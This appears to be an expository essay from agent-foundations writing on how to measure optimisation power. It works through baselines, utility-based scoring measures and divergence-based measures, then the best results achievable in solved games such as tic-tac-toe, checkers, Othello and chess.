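C(x, t) = R(xₜ | x) − the average of R(sₜ | s) over all s in S

The distribution over states still sets the scale, but the average gain of a comparison set S now represents what would have happened anyway. Suppose S has one state at each of the eight ranks, and each drifts up one rank except X7, which stays put. The average gain is 3/8 of a bit, so a system that goes from X3 to X6 scores 1.32 − 0.375, or 0.95 bits. If every state in S had started at X6 and drifted to X7, the average gain would be one bit, and the same move would score only 0.32 bits. The comparison states should therefore start about as high in the ranking as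 the system under study.

The three measures differ for a probe that rolls to the bottom of its crater. Its absolute optimisation is high, and so is its relative optimisation if it landed near the rim. Its counterfactual optimisation is about zero if it is compared with other probes that landed near the rim, because they all roll down too.

Altair reserves "optimisation power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for what Altair calls absolute optimisation.

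### Does the baseline presuppose the agent?

In *Meaning and Agency*, Abram Demski (2023) objects that building the baseline requires already knowing where the agent is. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport in a strange city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. If he used his real beliefs as the baseline, he would imagine the friend turning at random and still reaching the airport on time, so arriving would score almost nothing.

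To get a useful baseline, Yudkowsky has to ignore the fact that his friend is trying to get to the airport, but still take the streets and the car into account. People can often do this, but Demski suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector" to identify the agent before removing it. He concludes that we can use the measure to check an agent somebody has already found, but not to find one.

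*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished web page on the foundations of optimisation, describes a related dilemma. Probabilities for a system that includes the agent already account for everything the agent does, while leaving the agent out means intervening in the system, at least on paper. The second option seems acceptable, since switching off a robot to see what happens is also an intervention. But it requires knowing which switch to use, which is Demski's point.

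Altair replied to Demski that deleting a known optimiser does not seem so strange. When he admires a friend's competence, he finds it informative to imagine what a typical person would do in the same situation. He also proposed a method that deletes nothing, which is to average the optimisation of every possible course the system could follow and compare the actual course with that average. The average would include the optimiser, but all the other courses would outweigh it.

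Altair credited this idea to Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), but Demski did not find it there. Flint studies a closed system that contains both the optimiser and whatever it optimises, and asks whether the system tends towards a small set of states from many starting points. An optimiser can be identified as a region where a small disturbance stops the system from reaching those states. Demski agreed that this approach avoids having to imagine the system without the agent, but it does not compare anything with an average course.

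*The optimization toolbox* describes a similar test in Conway's Game of Life, in which you change some cells, run the board again, and see whether the optimisation disappears. If it does, the optimiser is probably in those cells. Altair notes an exception, where changing empty cells might create a moving pattern that hits the optimiser and stops it, even though the optimiser did not include those cells. The test also needs a preference ordering from the start, so it can locate an optimiser for a given goal but doesn't show which goal to look for.

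Demski's own proposal uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Alice, the observer, regards Bob as optimising for a goal if, on learning Bob's choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. She doesn't have to imagine what would happen without Bob. However, this test gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number of bits.

Demski suggested ranking one agent above another if Alice would still follow the first agent's choice after learning the second's, but a commenter found that such rankings can be inconsistent. Suppose Alice must guess a hidden coin flip. Yves guesses wrong a quarter of the time and Zoe one time in a hundred, while Xavier doesn't guess and signals only when Zoe is wrong. Alice follows Yves whether or not Xavier signals, and follows Zoe whatever Yves guesses, so Zoe should rank above Xavier. But when Xavier signals, Alice does not follow Zoe, because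 she knows Zoe is wrong. Demski's proposal therefore does not replace a scale in bits.

His objection rules out discovering agents by computing their optimisation power against such a baseline. It matters much less when someone already knows which agent to measure. For example, scoring a chess program against random moves requires knowing where the program's moves enter the game, which one can know without a theory of agency.

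### Does the score describe the world or the observer?

The commenter who gave the two-button example raised a broader objection. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measure of optimisation should reflect this, but a plain count of possible worlds does not, because it includes the same worlds in both places. Baseline probabilities can fix this. If someone wandering aimlessly would end up with a taco one time in eight in Berkeley and one time in 65,536 in the desert, getting one scores 3 bits in Berkeley and 16 in the desert.

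But the commenter asked how we know that the taco is less likely in the desert. Working that out means working out how hard the task is, which is what the measure was supposed to tell us. The commenter therefore considers finding the right default distribution "the entire problem".

This objection is right that the formula only converts a probability into bits and doesn't explain difficulty. Someone still has to choose the baseline, for instance by deciding whether the aimless wanderer in the desert has a car. After that, they can often find the probability by experiment, without knowing in advance how hard the task is. The objection is much stronger where nobody can run the experiment, as with the effect of a whole civilisation on its planet.

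Garrett Baker, another commenter, thought that the measure depends on the observer's ignorance. The more someone knows about how an agent works, the less its results surprise them, and the less of an optimiser it seems to be. Someone who writes an optimisation program and knows what result it will reach would have to say that it does not optimise at all. Altair replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was present.

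Baker still objected, comparing the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which would be a poor start for atomic theory. Altair answered that he defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, and that Yudkowsky's formula only measures how much of it there is, as length measures an object without defining what an object is. The taco commenter replied that, unlike an object's length, a probability depends on who assigns it. In thermodynamics, defining entropy as an observer's uncertainty raises a similar puzzle, since it seems to imply that ice melts because the observer becomes less certain about it.

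Altair hopes to solve this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either. In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) he argues that the states that look optimised are generally those with short descriptions. A sequence of coin flips that matches the binary digits of pi looks random, but a short program can print it. He was still working on the mathematics in 2023.

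The idea seems unlikely to replace the baseline, because it ignores what the agent wants. A casino wants its cards thoroughly shuffled, but such a pack usually has a longer description than a new one, so by this standard a good shuffling machine would undo optimisation.

Altair's reply to Baker does answer the original complaint. Knowing exactly how the tidying robot works does not change what would happen in the room without it, so the chance stays at 1 in 2,048 and the score at 11 bits. More knowledge can even raise the score. If an owner becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy and lowers the chance to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits. Yudkowsky likewise counted a program that provably plays perfect checkers as a maximally powerful optimiser in that domain, even though its play would not surprise anyone who could follow the proof.

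However, the reply covers only knowledge of the agent, not knowledge of everything else. Someone who knew every detail of the room, and what everyone in the house was about to do, would know how the room would end up without the robot. If it would end up at least as tidy as it does with the robot, the robot scores 0; otherwise its score is infinite. Complete knowledge would therefore leave only two possible scores, though it would not stop the robot from being an optimiser, as Baker feared it would.

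Scores in between need a range of cases, which does not have to come from anyone's ignorance. A commenter defending the measure pointed out that one can treat it as a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. Using many rooms provides the range. If an experimenter leaves 2,048 messy rooms without the robot and one ends up tidy, tidying a room scores 11 bits. Everyone who accepts that set of rooms gets the same score, whatever they know about robots. People may still disagree about which rooms belong in the set, and including more rooms with tidy owners would lower the score.

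## Scoring gambles and differences in value

A list of outcomes and a baseline are enough to score a single result, but many agents control only how likely each outcome is. A tidying robot may leave a room spotless on most days and knock over a lamp on the others. Its owner wants to score the robot's way of working rather than its result on one day.

The simplest method is to score every outcome that the action might lead to and average the scores, weighting each by its probability:

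average score of action a = Σ pₐ(x) × OP(x)

Here pₐ(x) is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a, and Σ sums over all outcomes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* wanted to reserve the name "optimisation power" for this average. A machine's total grows with every run, as Deep Blue's did with every win, so solving a 3-bit puzzle twice gives a total of 6 bits but an average of 3.

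### Armstrong's gamble

Armstrong tried such rules on his eight equally likely outcomes. Suppose an agent can arrange an even chance of X4 or X7. Those outcomes score 1 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits, the same as the score for reaching X6 with certainty.

He first ruled out giving a gamble extra bits for uncertainty alone. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, does this for mixtures, and optimisation power resembles entropy in that both add up across independent processes. But if optimisation power treated mixtures the same way, the gamble would score one more bit for the uncertainty about which outcome occurs, bringing it to 3 bits, as many as X7 for certain. An even chance of the best outcome or a worse one can't be as good as the best outcome for certain.

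His case against plain averaging begins with the utilities 0 to 7. If the utility of X7 is raised to ten trillion and nothing else changes, the gamble becomes vastly better than X6. If the utility of X6 is then raised to ten trillion minus one, X6 for certain becomes about twice as good as the gamble. The ranking and the probabilities stay the same throughout, so averaging still gives both options 2 bits. Any rule that uses only the ranking and the probabilities, not just averaging, must compare the two options in the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

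Armstrong also tried counting the gambles themselves as outcomes. There are infinitely many ways to divide the probability among eight outcomes, and he weighted them all equally. X7 for certain is then the best of infinitely many options and scores infinitely many bits. Under an averaging rule, a gamble that gives X7 with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and X0 otherwise would also score infinitely many bits, although nearly every other gamble is better.

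A commenter replied that nobody should expect averaging to work on such a list, and proposed ranking the gambles by *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of their utilities, and measuring how much of the list is at least as good. With utilities 0 to 7, X6 for certain scores 12.3 bits, while Armstrong's gamble has an expected utility of 5.5 and scores 8.2 bits. These scores follow the utilities, but they depend on a list of gambles that the agent may be unable to arrange, and there is no reason to think all of them would be equally likely without an agent.

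### Taking luck out of the average

An agent with no influence over the eight outcomes still averages 1.09 bits. Because scores add up, a hundred rounds would give it about 109 bits, although it has achieved nothing. The remedy is to subtract what the baseline would average by itself:

credit = average score under the action − average score under the baseline

After the subtraction, any agent that leaves the probabilities as they were gets 0. The amount subtracted depends on the domain. It is 0.5 bits for a coin toss where heads is better, and close to 1.44 bits for a long list of equally likely outcomes without ties. Subtracting it doesn't change the gap between two agents in the same domain, but it matters for a total over several kinds of task, which would otherwise include a different amount of luck from each.

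Altair noticed the same oddity in a footnote in his *Draft* introduction to optimisation. A randomly chosen state has an even chance of being in the top half of the ranking, so the "default" amount of optimisation is in some sense one bit. He would have expected an average state to score zero and the worst state to score below zero. The counterfactual measure in *The optimization toolbox* makes a similar correction for changes over time.

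After the subtraction, Armstrong's gamble and getting X6 for certain both score 0.91 bits. The correction removes the credit for luck, but it can't show which option is worth more.

### The 2023 desiderata

In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would show this. Their model was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which gave a vague idea a standard unit, the bit. They asked whether utility functions could yield a measure of optimisation as probabilities had yielded a measure of information. The score would depend on the baseline, the probabilities after the action, and the utility function, and they wanted it to meet seven conditions:

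- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
- If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.
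- The measure is interesting and not weird.

The conditions about multiplying and adding come from the source of utility functions, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent's choices don't fix the function's unit or zero point, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An "interesting" measure is one that might lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly. A measure would be "weird" if, for example, someone could change its scores at will by adding an impossible outcome to the list.

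Averaging Yudkowsky's scores can rank a gamble above a guaranteed outcome with higher expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show this with three equally likely outcomes, which have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting 3 for certain scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An even gamble between 0 and 4 has an average score of half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

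Subtracting the baseline's average of 0.72 bits doesn't help, because it leaves −0.14 for the sure 3 and +0.07 for the gamble. The sure 3 is better than the baseline's expected utility of 2.33 but gets a negative score, while the gamble is worse than the baseline in expectation and gets a positive one. If the middle outcome were worth 1 instead of 3, the gamble would be the better choice and the scores would happen to be in the right order.

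### Why the conditions lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the first six conditions leave very little freedom. The proof goes roughly as follows.

The condition about choosing at random implies that the score of an action is an average of scores for single outcomes. Call these scores f(x). Since actions with higher expected utility must score higher, averaging f ranks all gambles exactly as averaging the utilities does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point, so f is the utility function again on another scale. The zero point follows from the condition that unchanged expected utility scores zero. What remains is

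score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility under the baseline) / scale

The scale may depend on the baseline and the utility function, as long as it changes in proportion when the unit of utility changes. For example, it could be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. With utilities from 0 to 7, a guaranteed X6 scores (6 − 3.5)/7, or 0.36, and Armstrong's gamble scores 0.29.

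Strictly, the conditions need to exclude agents that are completely indifferent to what happens. As all the utilities shrink proportionally towards zero, the score must stay the same, then drop suddenly to zero when every outcome is worth the same. That drop breaks the condition about small changes.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence, because a subtler choice of scale could still turn out to be interesting. The result is often described as an impossibility, but it depends on the measure being interesting, which has no formal definition. The choice of scale matters in practice. If the scale is the range of utilities, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 cuts the score of X6 from 0.36 to 0.0025. The highest and lowest utilities should therefore come from outcomes that can happen.

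In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair had tentatively tried another scale, dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by the size of the expected utility. Here, that means dividing the gain by the size of the baseline's expected utility, which gives X6 a score of 0.71. Adding 100 to every utility should make no difference, but it reduces the score to 0.02.

One commenter rejected the conditions that tie the score to expected utility. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to maximise income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimisation when it may be much harder to pull off. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit, since the ability to rob banks is not very impressive in someone who neither enjoys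 it nor makes much money from it.

Both sides have a point, because Yudkowsky's score measures how rare a result is under the baseline, whereas the 2023 conditions require a measure of how valuable it is. Another commenter concluded that anyone who wants to account for utilities should stop using bits and report the gain in expected utility over the baseline. This is the simplest solution when the utilities have a familiar unit, such as money or lives saved.

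*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses the separate question of how far an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal. It defines a measure of this and gives algorithms for computing it. The measure works with a known utility function, or with a class of candidates when we don't know which one the agent might be pursuing.

### Utility as the length of a description

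John Wentworth, another writer on agent foundations, found a way to express expected utility in bits. He starts from the idea behind Morse code, which gives the common letter "e" a single dot and the rare letter "q" four symbols. The best code for a set of probabilities q gives outcome x a description of −log₂ q(x) bits. Wentworth chooses the probabilities so that outcomes with high utility get short descriptions. In base two,

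q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y

The description of x then takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens it by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length, which is called the *cross-entropy*. For someone who wants a house, the code gives shorter descriptions to worlds that contain the house than to worlds with piles of timber, so building the house shortens the world's description.

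With utilities 0 to 7, the baseline needs 4.49 bits on average and X6 needs 1.99, so getting X6 for certain saves 2.5 bits, which equals its gain in expected utility (6 − 3.5). But doubling all the utilities doubles the saving to 5 bits without changing the agent's preferences, so MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the idea as a measure of optimisation power. Wentworth had not intended it as one. A commenter thought the unit of utility could be meaningful for agents that choose better options more often but don't always choose the best, since it would show how large a difference has to be before the agent responds to it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that this was possible but asked where the unit would come from.

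Impossible outcomes don't affect the savings, because they change Z, which lengthens every description by the same amount. Wentworth uses the same property for infinite lists. If Z is infinite, every description is infinitely long, but one can still be 2 bits shorter than another.

### Weighting the baseline by utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had also tried to adapt Yudkowsky's formula, by replacing the target's share of the baseline's *probability* with its share of the baseline's *expected utility*. To fix the zero point, they measured every utility from that of the worst outcome, w:

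score of x = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x / the same sum over all outcomes ]

The outcomes at least as good as X6 are worth 6 and 7, which sum to 13 out of a total of 28, so X6 scores log₂(28/13), or 1.11 bits.

They abandoned the formula because, they write, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring can make the score arbitrarily low. Nearly all of the baseline's expected utility then comes from avoiding that outcome, and the agent gets no credit for this because the outcome was certain to be avoided anyway.

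With the formula as printed, the score rises towards Yudkowsky's ordinal score instead of falling to zero. If the impossible outcome is worth −M, every other utility, measured from the new worst outcome, grows by M, and the score of X6 becomes log₂((28 + 8M)/(13 + 2M)). That is 1.71 bits for M = 10 and just under 2.00 for M = 1,000, and it approaches log₂(8/2) = 2 bits as M grows. When M is large enough, the original differences in utility hardly matter and the fraction becomes a plain share of probability. The complaint is still justified, because an outcome that can't happen can nearly double the score.

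One can exclude impossible outcomes when looking for the worst one, but a more serious fault is that the formula can score an unlikely success at 0. Suppose a lock has 1,024 equally likely combinations, and only the one that opens it has any value. Finding that combination scores 10 bits by Yudkowsky's formula but 0 by this one, because the successful outcome supplies all of the baseline's expected utility. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the second best of three outcomes should score higher if it is nearly as good as the best, but it scores 0 whatever its value, because the worst outcome always contributes nothing to the sum.

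A commenter proposed measuring utilities from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. One of the two authors pointed out that if the status quo means the baseline's expected utility, the formula divides by zero because the gains and losses across all outcomes cancel.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, who also works on agent foundations, suggested dropping the condition about choosing at random. His measure starts with *disturbance*, the amount by which an action changes the probabilities, for better or worse. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small improvement gets a low score, because most of that disturbance was unnecessary.

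To measure disturbance, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a baseline p and new probabilities q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x))

D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from p in a code designed for q. The score is the smallest value of D(p‖q) over every q whose expected utility is at least that of the action. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the baseline.

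For X6 with certainty, the q that reaches an expected utility of 6 with the fewest bits gives X7 a probability of about 65% and spreads the rest over the other seven outcomes. The score is 1.07 bits, compared with 0.62 for Armstrong's gamble, so the order is now right. The measure also gets the signs right in the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, where the sure 3 scores 0.14 bits and the gamble scores −0.02. An agent with no influence scores 0 without any subtraction.

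However, an agent that gets the best outcome with certainty scores infinity. The only q with an expected utility of 7 is the one that makes X7 certain. It gives probability zero to seven outcomes that the baseline allows, and any one of these is enough to make the divergence infinite. The same happens in any domain where the best outcome isn't already certain. With eight equally likely outcomes, the baseline gets X7 one time in eight, so an infinite score for always getting it is hard to defend.

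Adding an impossible outcome can also ruin the measure if the outcome is good enough. Suppose it is worth 1,000. A q that gives it a probability of about 0.25% already has an expected utility of 6 and hardly differs from the baseline. The score of X6 falls from 1.07 bits to 0.004, and that of X7 falls from infinity to 0.005. Adding a terrible impossible outcome makes no difference, because the minimising q gives it zero probability.

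The natural remedy is to take the minimum only over feasible distributions, but "feasible" can mean two things. Allowing every mixture of outcomes that can happen removes the imaginary windfall and restores the original scores. Allowing only the distributions that the agent's own actions can produce is stricter and never lowers a score. Suppose an agent can secure X7 with any probability up to one half, and otherwise leaves things to the baseline. At full effort its expected utility is 5.25, which scores 0.46 bits if every mixture is allowed and 0.60 if only the agent's own options are. The looser restriction is better, because under the stricter one an agent that can only choose one outcome for certain would score infinity for any improvement, since each of its options excludes outcomes that the baseline allows.

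Exchanging the two distributions, so that the score is the smallest D(q‖p), solves both problems. X7 for certain then scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits, X6 scores 1.01, and the gamble scores 0.60. Any q that gives positive probability to an outcome with baseline probability zero has an infinite divergence, so such outcomes don't affect the minimum. This score also stays close to Yudkowsky's idea of rarity. By Harald Cramér's theorem, the chance that n independent draws from the baseline would average at least as much utility as the action is roughly 2^(−n × score). Since X6 scores 1.01, a hundred draws would average 6 or more about once in 2¹⁰¹ tries.

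The table compares the measures on the eight outcomes with utilities 0 to 7. The last two columns show what happens to the score of X6 when someone adds an impossible outcome.

| Measure | X7 for certain | X6 for certain | Even gamble on X4 or X7 | X6, with an impossible −1,000 | X6, with an impossible +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in expected utility (also bits saved in Wentworth's code) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
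| Average bits, less the baseline's average | 1.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Utility-weighted bits | 2 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Garrabrant's measure | Infinite | 1.07 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.004 |
| Garrabrant's measure, distributions exchanged | 3 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

A drawback of both versions of Garrabrant's measure is that they score a whole distribution, so one can't score each result separately and average the scores. One first has to know or estimate the probabilities of the action's possible results.

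Their scores also don't always add up across independent tasks. Suppose an agent secures X7 in one copy of the domain and has no influence in a second copy. The exchanged version gives it 3 bits for the first and 0 bits for the second. But if the agent's utility is the sum of the two, a modest improvement in each copy would give the same total, and the joint score is only 0.90 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered conditions for sequences of events the most interesting direction for further work, but had not pursued it.

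### Whether a ranking can be enough

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, doubts that rankings alone are of much use. Even when chance plays no part, a ranking of the states a system passes through can identify the worst, middle or best state, but cannot give an average. An agent judged by its worst state will try to prevent any decline, while one judged by its best needs to reach a peak only once. Numbering the states 0, 1, 2 and so on would make averages possible, but there is no reason to assume that the steps are equal in value.

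Chance makes the difficulty worse. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, and another reaches either the second best or the fourth best. The post argues that a ranking can't show which agent did better, so we need numerical values. This is right if, for example, the second agent reaches the second-best state 90% of the time. If it does so only half the time, the ranking is enough. The first agent is then at least as likely to reach any given rank or better, so its expected utility is higher whatever utilities fit the ranking.

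Converting ranks into bits with a baseline gives numbers, but as the post points out, choosing the agent with the most expected bits over time is the same as maximising a reward. The post concludes that if dealing with chance always requires this step, the purely ordinal idea is much less interesting.

The conversion also introduces a utility function that nobody chose, in which each halving of the baseline probability is worth as much as the one before. An agent that maximised its average bits would give up a sure one-in-five-hundred result for an even chance of a one-in-a-million result, even if losing the gamble meant the worst possible outcome. Average bits are therefore a poor target for an agent, though they may still be useful as a description.

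Altair takes the opposite view. His *Draft* insists that the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function", because measuring optimisation requires knowing which states are better, but not how much better. In his view, utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between uncertain results. An agent might rank five states from A (worst) to E (best). To choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E, it would have to decide how much better E is than D. Natural selection never faces such a choice, and neither does gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their error.

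One commenter objected that even an agent needn't compare the two gambles, since it could pick one at random. Another suggested that weights could come from frequencies, without an agent. If a ball rolling downhill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, that ratio might serve as something like a utility. The commenter noted that using the same weights to measure how well the ball had optimised would be circular.

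Altair replied that he had never needed weights, and that he worked only with deterministic systems, where each starting state leads to a single course of events and the question of how often something happens doesn't arise. His position is sound in that setting, because Yudkowsky's formula needs only a ranking and a baseline to score a state that a system has reached. It doesn't extend to comparing agents by their average results, because choosing an average commits one to a view of how much better one outcome is than another. With only a ranking, one can still report how often each agent reached each rank or better, and call one agent superior if it did so at least as often as the other at every rank and more often at some.

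## Finding the best result that rules and opponents allow

Comparing two agents shows which did better, but not whether either could have done better still. To know that, we need to know the best result the domain allows. Sometimes this depends only on the rules. For example, no sequence of legal moves can solve a Rubik's Cube that has a single twisted corner. In a game, the best result also depends on how the other player plays.

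If chance plays no part and both players can see everything, one can in principle compute the ceiling exactly. (With dice or cards, one also has to average over the chance events.) Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show how. Players take turns marking squares on a 3 by 3 grid, starting with X. The first to complete a line of three wins, and if the board fills up without a line, the game is a draw.

### The value of a game

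The *value* of a game is the result when neither player makes a mistake. More exactly, X has a policy that guarantees at least this result whatever O does, and O has a policy that stops X from getting more. Every game of this kind has a value if it must end and one player's gain is the other's loss.

*Backward induction* finds the value by starting at the end. The rules settle the result of every finished game. Each earlier position s then takes its value from the positions s′ that are one move later:

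V(s) = the best V(s′) for X, if X is to move
V(s) = the worst V(s′) for X, if O is to move

In the position below it is X's turn, and the numbers mark the three empty squares.

| X | O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **O** | **O** | **X** |
| **X** | **8** | **9** |

O is threatening to complete the middle column by taking square 8. X has three possible moves, O then has two replies, and X has to take the last square, so the game can continue in only six ways.

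| X's move | O's best reply | Result | Result after O's other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | Draw | X wins |
| 9 | 8 | O wins | X wins |
| 3 | 8 | O wins | Draw |

Taking 8 blocks O's middle column and threatens the bottom row, so O has to answer at 9, and the game is drawn. Taking 9 loses, although it threatens the bottom row and the right-hand column at once, because O completes the middle column before X can carry out either threat. Taking 3 loses in the same way. X's best move leads to a draw, so the position's value is a draw.

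Working back like this to the empty board shows that the whole game is a draw too.

### The opponent belongs to the domain

To score a tic-tac-toe result in bits we need a baseline, and the obvious one is that both players move at random. The US National Security Agency's *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018) asks how often such a game is drawn. If we imagine the players filling the rest of the board after someone has won, every order of filling the nine squares is equally likely. X ends up with five squares and O with four, which can happen in 126 ways. Of these, 16 contain no line of three, so the chance of a draw is 16/126, or 12.7%. X completes a line first in 58.5% of games, and O wins the remaining 28.8%.

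A win for X therefore scores −log₂ 0.585, or 0.77 bits, and a draw scores −log₂ 0.712, or 0.49 bits. No policy for X can beat a perfect opponent, so the most X can get against one is a draw. On this baseline, a program that never loses still appears to fall 0.28 bits short in each of those games.

The mistake is to measure the result against one opponent and the baseline against another. The small position above shows what changes when both are measured against the same opponent. X's baseline is still random play.

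| Opponent | Score for a draw (bits) | Score for a win (bits) | Best X can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| O moves at random | 0.58 | 1.58 | Win half the games and draw the rest |
| O plays perfectly | 1.58 | Infeasible | Draw every game |

With its best play, X averages 1.08 bits against the random opponent and 1.58 against the perfect one. X gets more bits against the perfect opponent despite worse results, because random moves do so badly against perfect play. Bits won from different opponents are therefore not directly comparable. The opponent is part of the domain, so the result, the baseline and the ceiling must all be measured against the same one.

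The value is the ceiling against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Against anyone else the ceiling may be higher, and the move that reaches it may do worse against a perfect opponent. Suppose O is a novice who blocks every threat but never notices a chance to win. If X takes 8 in the position above, the novice blocks at 9 and the game is drawn. If X takes 9, the novice can block only one of the two threats. If the novice chooses between them at random, X wins half the time. The other half, the novice blocks at 8 and wins by accidentally completing the middle column. If X cares only about winning, X should take 9, even though the value of that move is a loss.

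In Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, Martin Gardner, who wrote a column on mathematical games, suggests that a tic-tac-toe machine might win more games against people by playing recklessly than by playing soundly, because sound play tends to end in draws. A true master would also have to study each opponent's typical mistakes and allow for novices improving with practice. The best achievable result against a person may therefore change while one is trying to measure it.

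### Games with a proven value

*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) distinguishes four things that people mean when they call a game solved:

- *Ultra-weakly solved*: someone has proved the value of the starting position, perhaps without finding a way to achieve it.
- *Weakly solved*: there is also a strategy that achieves it from the start.
- *Strongly solved*: there is a strategy that achieves the value of every position that can arise, including those that follow a mistake.
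- *Ultra-strongly solved*: the strategy also improves the chances of getting more than the value from an opponent who makes mistakes.

A weak solution is enough to establish the best result a player can get against perfect play, and it takes far less work than examining every game. A proof that White can at least draw needs only one good move for White in each position it considers, but it must cover every reply by Black. If each player always had b moves and the game lasted d moves in total, there would be bᵈ possible games, but a proof for one side would need to cover only about the square root of that number. A second proof, that Black can also at least draw, shows that White can't do better.

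Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues solved checkers this way. *Checkers is solved* (2007) reports that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and dozens of computers worked on it almost continuously from 1989. In hindsight, Schaeffer (2007) considers it naive to have started the project, given the game's size and the computers of the day.

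The team combined a search forwards from the opening with tables of endgames, which, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*, they built backwards from finished games. It took seven years to cover every position with up to eight pieces, and in 1997 Schaeffer suspended the work because the computers weren't powerful enough to go further. The tables eventually covered positions with up to ten pieces and held 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. That is only about one in 13 million of all possible positions, but the forward search could stop as soon as it reached a position in the tables.

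Othello is larger, with about 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that it too is a draw. The paper prints one perfect game, and if either player departs from it, Takizawa's software can take the other side and guarantee at least a draw. The proof is too large to check by hand, so confidence in it depends on the programs that produced it. The natural test is for someone else to repeat the computation with different programs.

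In chess, only the endings are solved. The Syzygy endgame tables, which engines consult during play, cover positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. In the Season 27 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known contest between chess programs, 34% of the games stopped because the tables already gave the result (My TCEC Experience, *Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025).

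### Estimating the ceiling in chess

Nobody has proved what result perfect play in chess would produce, but most people who study the question expect a draw. *Black is OK. White has a problem*, a Hindustan Times column on the 2026 world championship match, gives the usual evidence. Most games between engines are drawn, as are most correspondence games, where players may consult a computer. Openings that once seemed to favour White have looked increasingly even as analysis has deepened. If White had a forced win, stronger play should have come closer to finding it.

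This is good evidence, though not proof, because engines that all missed the same winning plan would also draw with each other.

The draw rate depends on who is playing. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) covers 243,600 fast games between many engines. White won 29.4% of them, Black won 6.0% and 64.5% were drawn. In Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the leading engine, Stockfish 18, won 8,829 of 27,000 games, drew 16,773 (62%) and lost 1,398. It drew about 70% of its games against Reckless, its closest rival there.

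Ratings are a limited guide to how close a player is to perfect play. On the Elo scale, which chess uses, a player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. The scale measures only differences between players, so each list has its own zero point and none has a mark for perfect play. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612 on a single processor. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3829 and 4093 on two lists for chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. Another engine, Reckless, is 7 points behind it on one of these lists and 8 points ahead on the other. Tests of the newer Stockfish 19 were just beginning.

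If chess is a draw with perfect play, even a perfect player couldn't build a large lead over an engine that hardly ever loses from the normal starting position. A small lead could then mean either that two engines are equally good or that one is better but the rules of chess limit how far ahead it can get.

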